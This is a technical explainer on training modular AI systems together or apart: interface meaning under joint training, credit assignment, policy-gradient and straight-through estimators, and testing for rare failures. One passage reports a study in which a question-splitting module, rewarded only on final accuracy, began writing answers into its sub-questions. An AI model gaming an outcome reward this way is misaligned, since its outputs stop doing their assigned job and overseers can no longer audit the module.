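# Training modular AI systems end to end: gradients, outcome rewards and what becomes of the interfaces

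## Modules, interfaces and what it means to train them together

Many AI systems consist of several parts with separate jobs. In a question-answering system, a search component finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In a self-driving car, one network locates other vehicles and another plans a path between them. A module is a part with its own inputs, outputs and assigned job. An interface is what one module passes to the next, including both the data (a passage of text, a list of objects, a vector of numbers) and its intended meaning.

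Engineers can train each module alone, on examples of its own job, or train two or more modules together on a measure of the whole system's result, which is called joint or end-to-end training. Joint training can raise the system's score, but it can also change what the interface means, because the score measures only the final output.

### Three systems

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. Its retriever turns a question into a vector, compares that vector with stored vectors for 21 million Wikipedia passages, and passes the best matches to a generator, a language model that reads them and writes the answer. The interface between the two is ordinary text, which anyone can read. Builders today mostly leave the language model's weights unchanged, and *Retrieval-Augmented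 Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as coupling a frozen generator with a searchable body of knowledge.

A driving stack is the chain of software from a car's sensors to its steering. A perception module turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, and a planner picks a path. The object list is a structured interface because its designers fixed in advance what each entry stands for. A learned interface replaces the list with a vector whose meaning comes only from training. Structured interfaces let teams develop modules separately and trace a malfunction to its source, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out, but connecting the modules takes a lot of work. Companies still mostly deploy modular stacks, according to the survey *Toward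 Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), though researchers are trying many designs between modular and end-to-end.

The third system is a team of language models. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a leader assigns searches, searchers carry them out and report, and an answerer writes the final response. All these roles use one set of weights, and a prompt selects the role for each call. This is a shared policy, where "policy" means a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. A drawback is that an update meant for the searcher also changes the leader and the answerer. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes the alternative, separate policies, in which each role has its own weights.

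### Losses, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training procedure computes the gradient on some examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

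When modules are connected in sequence, the weights of an early module affect the loss only through the later ones. By the chain rule, the effect of an early weight on the loss equals its effect on the intermediate output, times the effect of the intermediate output on the final output, times the effect of the final output on the loss. Backpropagation computes these products, starting from the loss and working back to the first module.

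Two multipliers are enough to see it happen. Module A takes a number x, multiplies it by its only weight a, and passes on z = ax. Module B multiplies z by its only weight b, so the system's output is y = bz. The target is 6x and the loss is (y − 6x)². The slopes are then:

- for B's weight: 2(y − 6x) · z
- for A's weight: 2(y − 6x) · b · x

A's slope contains b. While the product ab is below 6, training pushes a up if b is positive and down if b is negative. Module A has no target of its own, so whether a change improves A depends on the B it is attached to. Modules that train together can therefore come to depend on each other's peculiarities, which is called co-adaptation.

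Backpropagation needs a derivative at every interface between modules, but many interfaces have none because they pass discrete outputs, such as the words a language model emits or the list a search engine returns. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using a policy gradient, which doesn't require a derivative of the score. The system makes several attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated outputs more likely.

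An outcome reward scores only the final result. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, explains that outcome rewards are popular because nobody has to label intermediate steps, and because a program can check the answer in mathematics or code. However, the same score applies to every step that led to the result. Tang and colleagues note that, for search agents, a reward computed from the final answer cannot show which searches were useful. Working out how much each module contributed is called credit assignment.

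### The ladder from separate to joint training

Joint training comes in degrees. At the low end, engineers train every module separately and then connect the results. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of multi-part systems, described this as the norm in mid-2025, with modules pretrained independently and no joint objective.

At the next level, a single module is trained on the system's result while the others stay frozen. *Beyond Pipelines* describes search agents in which a small planner learns what to look up and a large frozen model writes the answer. Freezing the large model fixes how it reads its input, so the planner has to adapt to it, but does not determine which of the two does the reasoning.

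In the most fully joint form of training, all the modules learn from one score. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, every agent in a team of language models learns from a single collective reward, with no separate credit for any agent, and even the roles emerge from training instead of being set by the designers. Many systems don't go that far. *MultiAgent-OPD*, for instance, keeps a team outcome as the objective but gives each role its own training signal.

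*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tests most of these approaches on the same retriever-generator systems. The figures below are averages over four systems on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

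| What trained | Exact match | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 0 |
| Retriever only, on labelled documents | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Generator only, beside a frozen retriever | 28.4 | 23.8 |
| Both separately, then combined | 29.3 | 27.4 |
| Generator first, then retriever, each beside a frozen partner | 30.0 | 61.0 |
| Both at once, on the final answer | 29.5 | 49.3 |

Most of the gain came from the generator. The three arrangements that trained both modules finished within a point of each other, so joint training added little accuracy here. Its advantage was that the retriever could learn from answers alone, whereas the separately trained retriever needed a dataset that marked the relevant documents. These were simple systems with generators of seven or eight billion parameters and one pass through the data, and the result may not carry over to longer chains of modules.

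For the separate-training row, the researchers trained the generator on passages from the old, untrained retriever and paired it with the new one only afterwards. Somewhat surprisingly, the two still worked together, probably because the interface was English text from a fixed collection, and a Wikipedia passage means the same thing whichever retriever found it.

### Two perfect runs that do not fit together

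The interface between the two multipliers has no such anchor. Suppose an engineer trains the pair twice, starting each time with a = 0 and a different random value of b.

- Run 1 starts with b at about 2.24 and ends at a = 2, b = 3.
- Run 2 starts with b at about −5.92 and ends at a = −1, b = −6.

(With very small steps, the starting point decides the end. Each step changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so a² and b² change by equal amounts and a² − b² keeps its initial value.)

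Both systems return 6x for every x, so the loss is zero and no test of inputs against outputs can tell them apart. But if A from run 1 is combined with B from run 2, the system multiplies by 2 and then by −6, and returns −12x. The opposite pairing returns −3x. Half of the possible pairings therefore fail, even though each module works correctly with the one it was trained with.

The runs differ because the loss fixes only the product ab. For an input of 10, the number passed across the interface is 20 in run 1 and −10 in run 2. Neither is wrong, since the training objective doesn't specify this number. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the system's behavior unchanged. More data would not remove this freedom. Nor would an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, because both runs would receive the full reward.

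Real networks have even more of this freedom. If the interface is a vector with a matrix multiplication on either side, one can multiply any invertible matrix into the first module and its inverse into the second without changing any output. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that, in systems trained on one global loss, an upgrade to perception can disrupt the reasoning and decisions that depend on it.

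The remedy in the toy case is to decide beforehand what z means. Suppose the designers specify that z is always twice the input. Then a = 2 in every run, the loss becomes (2b − 6)²x², and only b = 3 brings it to zero. Any B from any run now works with any A. The designers can also test module A on its own by checking that an input of 10 produces an output of 20. Without the specification, no such test was possible, because a suitable B could correct any output except zero.

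Fixing a = 2 still lets the system reach the target in this example, but choosing an interface's meaning in advance can rule out the best solution. If B could not multiply by more than 2, free training could still find a = 3 and b = 2 and match the target exactly, while the fixed interface would limit the system to 4x.

Lewis and colleagues used something close to this remedy, though for another reason. They trained the generator together with the retriever's question encoder but froze the document encoder, because updating it would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index of passages. As a side effect, the question encoder can improve, but its vectors must still match the fixed document vectors, so it cannot develop a separate coordinate system.

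Readable text is not always safe. Words have meanings before training starts, so two runs from the same language model begin with the same conventions, and to that extent the multipliers exaggerate the problem. But an outcome reward does nothing to keep a module in its assigned role. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a system in which one module was supposed to split a question into sub-questions for a weaker module to answer. Accuracy rose, and the splitting module increasingly wrote the answers into the sub-questions. The messages were still readable but were no longer sub-questions in any useful sense, a change that Cao and colleagues call role drift.

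### Why bounded services depend on this

Being able to say what each module does matters for more than maintenance. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services instead of one general agent, a model he named Comprehensive AI Services (some surveys now use its acronym, CAIS, for compound AI systems in general). Each service would have a defined function and interface and perform a task of bounded scope and duration. People could test it, replace it or have other services criticise its work, all of which requires knowing what it does. Drexler wrote that with end-to-end training, component functions might not be "identifiable, separable, and subject to intensive training and testing". He expected broad systems to avoid this problem, since he saw little advantage in training one undifferentiated network on radically different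 tasks. He may be right about a single giant network, but the multipliers point to a less obvious case, in which modules keep their own weights and a visible interface, yet module A's function can't be described without mentioning module B.

### What a builder or an assessor has to find out

A good score for the whole system leaves most of the practical questions open, including some that come up before training. One is whether the gain from joint training, which was less than a point on HotPotQA, is worth the extra hours and the looser interface. Another is how a training signal can get from one module to another when they exchange text or search results.

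Other questions arise once the system works. Does the generator still answer from the passages, or has it begun to answer from memory? If a better perception module becomes available next year, can the car's engineers install it without retraining the planner, and how would they measure what they lose? What would have kept the interface meaningful during training, and how much would it have lowered the score? Anyone assessing a system built from services also has to decide whether modules that were all trained on one score can still be judged separately, or whether they now amount to a single optimizer.

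## Deciding whether to train the parts together or apart

The small gain on HotPotQA came from a system with only two modules, both pretrained. In longer chains, or when modules start from random weights, the choice between training them together and training them apart can determine whether the system learns at all. There are good arguments for each, and most depend on whether anyone can label what passes between the modules.

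### What separate training can cost

Errors compound along a chain. Suppose three modules each get 95% of cases right, their errors are independent, and any wrong output makes the final result wrong. The system is then right about 86% of the time (0.95³). With ten such modules, it would be right about 60% of the time. Even if the errors are not independent, the system's failure rate can't exceed the sum of the modules' error rates, which is 15% for three modules.

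Joint training can beat the 86% because the later modules learn from the earlier modules' real mistakes. A planner that has only seen perfect object lists has never met a phantom car. One that learns behind the real detector can discover that an object visible for a single frame usually isn't there. (A planner trained behind a frozen detector can learn this too, so the point counts against training on ideal inputs more than against freezing.)

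Interfaces chosen by hand also discard information. An object list with only positions, speeds and types omits which way a pedestrian is looking, and no planner can recover that from the list. A learned interface can carry any information that helps lower the loss.

A module's own metric may also weight errors differently from the final task. Suppose detector A misses 2% of vehicles, all of them parked far from the road, while detector B misses 1%, half of them in the car's own lane. The car is safer with A, even though B has the better detection rate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) generalises this to agents that earn a reward at each step. If the step rewards rank a worse action above the best one, a policy that maximises them falls short on the final outcome, and it may also fall short if they rank the two actions equally. Joint training has no separate module metric to get wrong.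 Glasmachers (2017), who mostly criticises joint training in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, counts this among its merits.

Separate training doesn't always lower accuracy, though. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, split an image classifier into two modules. They trained the first on pairs of images from different classes, froze it, and then trained the second. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was about 94.9% and compared well with end-to-end training. They also proved that, for two modules, this procedure reaches the same minimum of the loss as end-to-end training. But the proof covers classification and requires knowing the second module's mathematical form in advance, so it doesn't show how to train a planner or a language model this way.

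### Testing for very rare failures

A fleet of cars that runs for years must have, and be shown to have, a very low failure rate. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) worked out how many examples this takes. Both were at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems.

Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of failure per example. A system that fails at twice that rate first fails after about 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, no test can tell it apart from a system that meets the target. Testing a system only from the outside therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and training is expected to take several orders of magnitude more.

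Their alternative is to break an accident into events that must all happen together. To hit another vehicle, for example, the car must have that vehicle in a dangerous position, its camera module must miss it, and its radar module must miss it too. Call the events z₁ to z_T. The main assumption is approximate independence: once the earlier events have happened, the probability of the next one is at most c times its usual value. It follows that

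P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the whole system directly to that level would take around 10¹⁸ examples. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would be enough to support the separate bounds with 95% confidence. The gap grows exponentially with the number of events, since a fourth event of the same kind would multiply the examples needed for the direct test by roughly a million and barely change the number needed for the component test.

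The 86% calculation multiplied success rates, because a chain fails if any module fails. This accident requires every safeguard to fail, so here we multiply failure rates instead. If each failure rate is 5%, a chain of three modules fails about 14% of the time, while three independent safeguards all fail together 0.0125% of the time. The theorem is therefore an argument for redundancy, and modules help because they make redundancy possible to describe and test.

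To cover the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the probabilities of the different types of accident, double the sum, and add the probability that the car fails even though every submodule works. (The doubling requires only that all the submodules work at least half the time.) They assume that the last term is close to zero and give a sudden tire explosion as an example of such a failure. That seems optimistic, since the term also includes failures in any situation that the designers forgot to assign to a submodule.

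Approximate independence is harder still to establish. Suppose heavy snow blinds the camera and the radar together in one example out of a billion. They then fail together at a rate of at least 10⁻⁹, whereas the product of their separate failure rates is about 10⁻¹². A test set of 16 million examples would almost certainly contain no such case. The theorem reduces the number of examples needed by assuming approximate independence, but checking that assumption would take an enormous number of examples.

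The result also concerns testing more than learning. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) describes it as a gap in verification. The same argument could apply to a jointly trained car if its camera and radar modules still produced detections that a tester could mark right or wrong. But a joint score doesn't penalise the camera module for missing a vehicle that the radar detects. The modules' separate failure rates, on which the bound depends, may therefore rise even as the car's overall performance improves.

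### When the final score carries almost no signal

The evidence on learning speed comes from experiments. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) built a task from small images that each contained one line. One network had to judge whether each line sloped up (+1) or down (−1), and a second had to output the product of these labels for k images. They trained the pair either on the product alone or with the slope labels as an additional target.

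The system learned the task quickly when it was trained with the slope labels. Without them, it learned the task with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even though it was trained for 20,000 steps rather than 2,500.

If the first network judges 55% of slopes correctly early in training and the second already multiplies perfectly, the output is right 55% of the time for one image but only 50.05% of the time for three, which is barely better than guessing. End-to-end training then has to learn from a margin of 0.05 percentage points, whereas training on slope labels could use the full 5 points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, for an idealised version of the task, that the information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of images, k. They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the real gradients and found that it nearly vanished at k = 3.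 Uninformative gradients therefore explain the failure without assuming that training got stuck in a bad local minimum.

Glasmachers found a similar failure with even simpler modules. Each had 94 weights and took a number from 1 to 10, passed it through only four hidden units, and had to output the same number. One module learned this easily, but when he stacked several and trained them on the final output, each additional module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs reached a limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task.

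He then stacked the same modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy on its own. One extra module slowed training and slightly reduced accuracy. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, the system learned nothing. His explanation is that the gradient at each module depends on the weights of all the others, so while none of them works, none gets a useful direction for updating its weights. The four-module stack still failed when the digit network started with well-tuned filters, because the modules above it were still random.

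His last experiment was a planning game in which one module learned how the world responds to moves and another chose five moves in advance. They had to learn together, since the planner needed a good world model and the world model needed the planner to explore. Only 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the rest, the robot settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties. Each module learned without trouble when the other was already correct, so training the world model first on random moves solved the problem.

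Glasmachers's tasks are somewhat contrived, as he acknowledges. His stacked modules also lacked the shortcut connections that many modern networks use to carry gradients past intermediate layers. The experiments show that end-to-end training can fail on modules that are easy to train alone, but not how often this happens in practical systems.

Wies and colleagues proved that labels for the intermediate steps can fix the problem. Their task was to say whether an unknown half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They gave the network the answers for pairs of bits from that half, then for groups of four, and so on up to the full answer. With these labels, the number of training steps grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The proof also requires that errors not compound when the network relies on its own earlier answers. To show this, they used the bound from the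 beginning of this section, that the total error is at most the sum of the step errors.

Wies and colleagues confirmed the gap on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. Without intermediate labels, it had learned nothing about the 32-bit version of the parity problem after more than two million steps, and with them it learned easily. The theorem extends to any function computable in polynomial time, provided that somebody supplies labels for enough of the steps, which is a demanding condition outside mathematics. The impossibility half of the parity result is also incomplete. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that uninformative average gradients do not prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches, must fail. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that the method can learn parities from specially chosen starting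 weights.

None of this requires separate training. Wies and colleagues trained one network on all the steps at once, and the successful system in the line experiment also had the final product as a target. The benefit came from labels at the interface, which engineers can add to joint training as an extra loss. Without such labels, separate training can be worse than joint training. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network whose layers can each multiply only two values. If the target is the product of four bits, the first layer gets a gradient of zero when it trains alone on the final answer, but the whole network can learn the task end to end.

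### Modules that already work

Most modules in current language systems start from pretrained models, so results from training from scratch may not apply to them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) returned to parity, this time over all 50 input bits. A quarter of their training examples included worked steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After ordinary pretraining on these examples, the model's most likely answer was no better than chance. Reinforcement learning on the final answer then quickly raised accuracy to 100%.

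This is because the pretrained model could already use the method but seldom did. In 25% of samples it wrote out the steps and got the right answer. In the rest it guessed, and half of those guesses were right. Keeping only the correct attempts for training raises the share with worked steps to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, and the next round raises it to 57%. Once the share exceeds a third, the worked answer becomes the model's most likely response.

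The same mechanism fails if earlier training has left nothing to amplify. In the hardest version of a multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and worked steps in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned the method in pretraining, and reinforcement learning couldn't recover it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. When only complete success earned a reward, models that had previously trained on the correct derivation reached about 85%, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10%.

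In the simplified linear model studied in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026), the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model produces the right answer. If the model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, but rewarding each step avoids this. In a small puzzle world, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) could predict which runs would learn a rare correct action. A run with about 35 groups of attempts in which the action succeeded had an even chance of learning it.

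Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step rewards, if the data cover the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take. This doesn't contradict the exponential result, because the hard cases there lack this coverage.

These studies trained single models, so extending their results to several modules is an inference. If three modules each do the right thing 90% of the time, independently, the whole system succeeds in 73% of attempts, which gives training many successes to reinforce. If each does the right thing only 10% of the time, the system succeeds in one attempt in a thousand. Joint training of pretrained modules should therefore work well when their new tasks resemble what they can already do, but Glasmachers's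 problem should return when they have to learn an unfamiliar way of working together.

A better final result doesn't guarantee better intermediate work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly got better at judging final answers, but later in training it got worse at judging individual steps. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which started out better at judging steps, improved at both.

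### What it costs to change a module later

Machine learning makes it hard to improve one module without affecting the others, even when they train separately. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

Suppose a detector reports every distance 10% too short. A planner trained on its output learns to brake at a reported 45 meters, when the real distance is 50. If another team then corrects the detector, the planner will brake 5 meters too late. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections. They also describe chains of models in which each model learns to correct the one before, until improving any single model makes the whole system worse. One remedy is to keep a frozen version of the old output until engineers have checked the new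 one, but this means maintaining several versions and using stale ones for longer.

So separate training alone doesn't make a module replaceable, but it lets engineers train and test each module against a written specification, such as true distance in meters. A test of the detector would have revealed the error in this example. Joint training on the final result gives no reason to fix it, as with the two multipliers.

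### Choosing an arrangement

With pretrained modules, it is sensible to train each one separately, connect them, and then measure what joint training adds. If the gain is large, engineers can train the modules together while keeping an extra loss on the interface labels. The need to replace or audit modules should count for more than a small gain in accuracy, because an interface's meaning is hard to restore after joint training.

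| Consideration | Train apart when | Train together when |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the interface | Labels are cheap and capture what the next module needs | Labels are missing, or a fixed format would discard useful information |
| Data volume | Examples of the whole task are scarce, or the target failure rate is too low to test directly | Examples of the whole task are plentiful and the connected modules already succeed on some of them |
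| Need to replace parts | Different teams or suppliers update modules on their own schedules | One team can retrain and release the whole system at once |
| Need to audit parts | Someone must check each module's output or trace a failure to its source | Tests of the final result are enough |

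## Sending a training signal through an interface that has no gradient

Backpropagation stops at an interface that passes words, tool calls or choices from a list, because the output jumps between options, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this first among the obstacles to training a multi-part system as a whole, and *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a fundamental difficulty. Joint optimization is still possible without a gradient at the interface, so a designer can't rely on a text interface alone to keep modules separate.

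The system's average score over many attempts has a gradient, even though no single attempt has one. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a small change in its weights changes these probabilities slightly. The average score therefore changes smoothly with the weights, even though the message itself changes abruptly. The practical problem is to estimate the gradient. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true gradient, and its variance measures how widely the samples scatter around that average.

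### Trying every option

Suppose a chooser picks one of two passages and an answerer reads it. The chooser gives each passage a number called a logit, and converts the logits l₁ and l₂ into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)). At the moment it picks passage 1 with probability 0.6 and passage 2 with probability 0.4. The answer is right with probability 0.2 after passage 1 and 0.7 after passage 2. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

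0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40

Raising the first logit moves probability from passage 2 to passage 1 at a rate of p₁p₂, or 0.24, and each unit of probability moved lowers the expected reward by 0.5. The exact gradient for the first logit is therefore 0.24 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.12, and for the second it is +0.12. A step of size 1 along this gradient lowers the probability of passage 1 to about 0.54 and raises the expected reward to about 0.43.

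This calculation has no bias or variance because it covers every option. For a retriever and a generator, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, write the general form as

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) × p(y | x, h)

where x is the question, y the answer and h runs over the passages. If the generator is a language model, its probability for the reference answer can be computed directly, without sampling any answers.

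The drawback is that the generator has to run once per passage, which is feasible with two passages but not with the 24 million Wikipedia passages that Cao, Wu and colleagues use. Two choices in a row with k options each would need k² runs. Retrieval systems therefore usually sum over only the top few passages, ten in this case, which biases the gradient. In the extreme case where our chooser keeps only the most probable passage, passage 1, and rescales its probability to 1, the gradient is zero and the chooser never learns that passage 2 is better. Without the rescaling, the gradient is 0.24 × 0.2 = +0.048, which pushes the chooser toward the worse passage.

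### Sampling one option and scoring the result

The policy gradient needs only one option per attempt. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic version, which he called REINFORCE. After each attempt, every weight w changes by

Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ ln p(chosen output) / ∂w

Here α is the step size, r is the reward and b is a baseline that the reward is compared with. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen output more likely. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward, provided the baseline doesn't depend on which output the system drew.

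The formula contains no derivative of anything downstream, so it works across any interface. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the modules' probabilities, for instance p(passage) × p(answer given passage), so its logarithm is a sum with one term per module. Each module can compute the gradient of its own term and needs only r from the rest of the system. Williams assumed that every unit in the network would receive this single number.

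In the example, ∂ ln p / ∂l₁ is 0.4 when the chooser draws passage 1 and −0.6 when it draws passage 2. Using the expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, the estimates are:

| Baseline | Passage 1 drawn (60%) | Passage 2 drawn (40%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.0600 |
| 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.0024 |
| 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

Without a baseline, drawing passage 1 makes that passage more likely, even though it is the worse choice, because its reward is positive. The larger push from drawing passage 2 corrects this on average. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.40 from each reward makes both draws shift probability toward passage 2 and cuts the variance by a factor of 25. The average update stays the same because the two directions, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0), and so does any constant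 multiple of them.

A slightly better baseline than the expected reward is an average that gives more weight to the rewards of rarer outputs. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) showed in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that this baseline gives the lowest variance for a two-way choice. Here it is 0.50 and removes the variance entirely. Group-relative methods, now common for language models, instead use the average score of several attempts at the same question.

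However, a real answer is either right or wrong, so the reward is 0 or 1 and never 0.2 or 0.7. This adds 0.0456 to every variance in the table. The variance is then 0.048 with a baseline of 0.40 and 0.106 with none, so the baseline cuts it by only about half. Even with the baseline, 24% of attempts push the wrong way, because passage 1 happened to produce a right answer or passage 2 a wrong one. Even for a single choice between two passages, the system needs about 13 attempts with the baseline, and about 29 without it, for the average estimate to be two standard errors from zero.

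### Replacing the hard choice with a smooth one

In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues call REINFORCE a score-function estimator and contrast it with pathwise estimators, which differentiate through the sample itself. Pathwise estimators use more information because they account for how the result would change if the input to the next module changed slightly. A discrete choice cannot change slightly, so researchers approximate such a change.

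The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice in the forward pass but treats the choice as smooth in the backward pass. Suppose the answerer could also read a blend of the two passages, with weight t on passage 2, and its chance of a right answer were 0.2 + 0.5t², which matches the real values of 0.2 for passage 1 and 0.7 for passage 2. The slope is t, so it is 0 when the chooser draws passage 1 and 1 when it draws passage 2. Raising the first logit lowers passage 2's probability at a rate of 0.24, so the two gradient estimates are 0 and −0.24. Averaged over draws, the estimate is −0.096, while the true gradient is −0.12, and more samples would not remove this error.

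The error arises because the method uses the slope at one end in place of the difference between the ends. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows this formally by deriving one form of the estimator as a linear approximation to a finite difference. If the chance of a right answer had followed a straight line between 0.2 and 0.7, both draws would have given exactly −0.12. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of hard choices, but not necessarily through several. Even with one choice, it could have the wrong sign if the curve sloped downward at both ends and rose only in the middle.

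Jang, Gu and Poole devised a different approximation in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). They add random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability and apply a softmax with a temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the largest ln pᵢ + gᵢ is the same as drawing from the original probabilities. If the noise in our example is 0.1 for passage 1 and 0.3 for passage 2, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.89 and 0.11. The weights are differentiable with respect to the logits, so backpropagation can continue through them.

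A low temperature keeps the blend close to a real choice but makes the gradients vary widely, and a high one does the opposite. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but keep it above zero. If the next module can't accept a blend, a straight-through version uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax derivative in the backward pass.

Neither bias nor variance is always the worse problem. Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier in which a small network switched parts of a larger one on and off. The biased straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased estimator. The unbiased estimator also needed a step size 100 times smaller for the switching network than for the rest. But Jang and colleagues trained generative models of digits with ten-way choices and found that the straight-through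 estimator did no better than REINFORCE (losses of 110.9 and 110.6), while Gumbel-softmax beat both with 101.5.

How well an estimator works also depends on where in the network the choice is made. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below about 93% with the simplest straight-through estimator in a hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with a different estimator there and a straight-through one only at the output. *MuProp* (2015) instead uses the downstream slope only as a baseline and corrects for its average effect, which keeps the estimate unbiased. It beat straight-through training on some tasks.

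These were small networks, and each choice had two or ten options. A message from a language model has dozens or hundreds of words, each drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the results may not carry over. Smooth approximations also need a downstream module that can be differentiated with respect to its input. They suit two neural networks controlled by one team, but they don't work when the downstream module is a search engine or a calculator.

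### Training a stand-in for the blocked module

If a module has no derivative, engineers can train a network to imitate it and send the gradient through the imitation. *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces* (Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach Estimate and Replace. One network reads the input and produces arguments for an ordinary program, such as an adder. A second network learns to predict the program's output and passes gradients back to the first. After training, the real program replaces the second network.

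One task was to add up handwritten digits when only the total was labelled. The first network learned to recognise individual digits with 98.6% accuracy without having labels for them. On sequences of ten digits, the system's average error was 0.42, against 1.42 for a fully neural system, and it needed fewer updates than a reinforcement-learning agent. On simple questions about which of two numbers was greater, the system reached 96.6% accuracy with 250 training examples, while a network trained only on the answers reached 53.3%.

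The interface kept its meaning here because the real adder was fixed, much as a was fixed at 2 in the pair of multipliers. The adder was in effect a frozen module with a known specification, so a reader that learned some private code for the digits would have produced wrong totals.

The imitation has to be accurate on the inputs the first network gives it. If it trains in advance on random inputs, it may be poor on the ones it later receives. If it trains alongside the first network, its early inputs are mostly nonsense. Jacovi and colleagues trained the imitation in advance and then continued training it alongside the first network. An imitation can also become too confident. Its output then barely responds to changes in the input, so the gradient almost vanishes, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

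In the two-passage example, a stand-in that predicts rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.7 gives a gradient of −0.072, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. If the stand-in ranks the passages wrongly, training moves the chooser toward the worse one for as long as the error lasts. Some driving systems avoid the need for a stand-in by using a planner designed to be differentiable from the start.

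*Optimas* applies a similar idea to whole systems. Wu and colleagues train a local reward function for each module, a model that predicts how much an output will help the final result. For training data, they have a module produce two candidate outputs, run the rest of the system on each, and record which scores better on average. The module can then be trained against its local reward without running the whole system every time. A language model can be trained this way with reinforcement learning, and a module whose model is fixed can have its prompt or settings adjusted instead.

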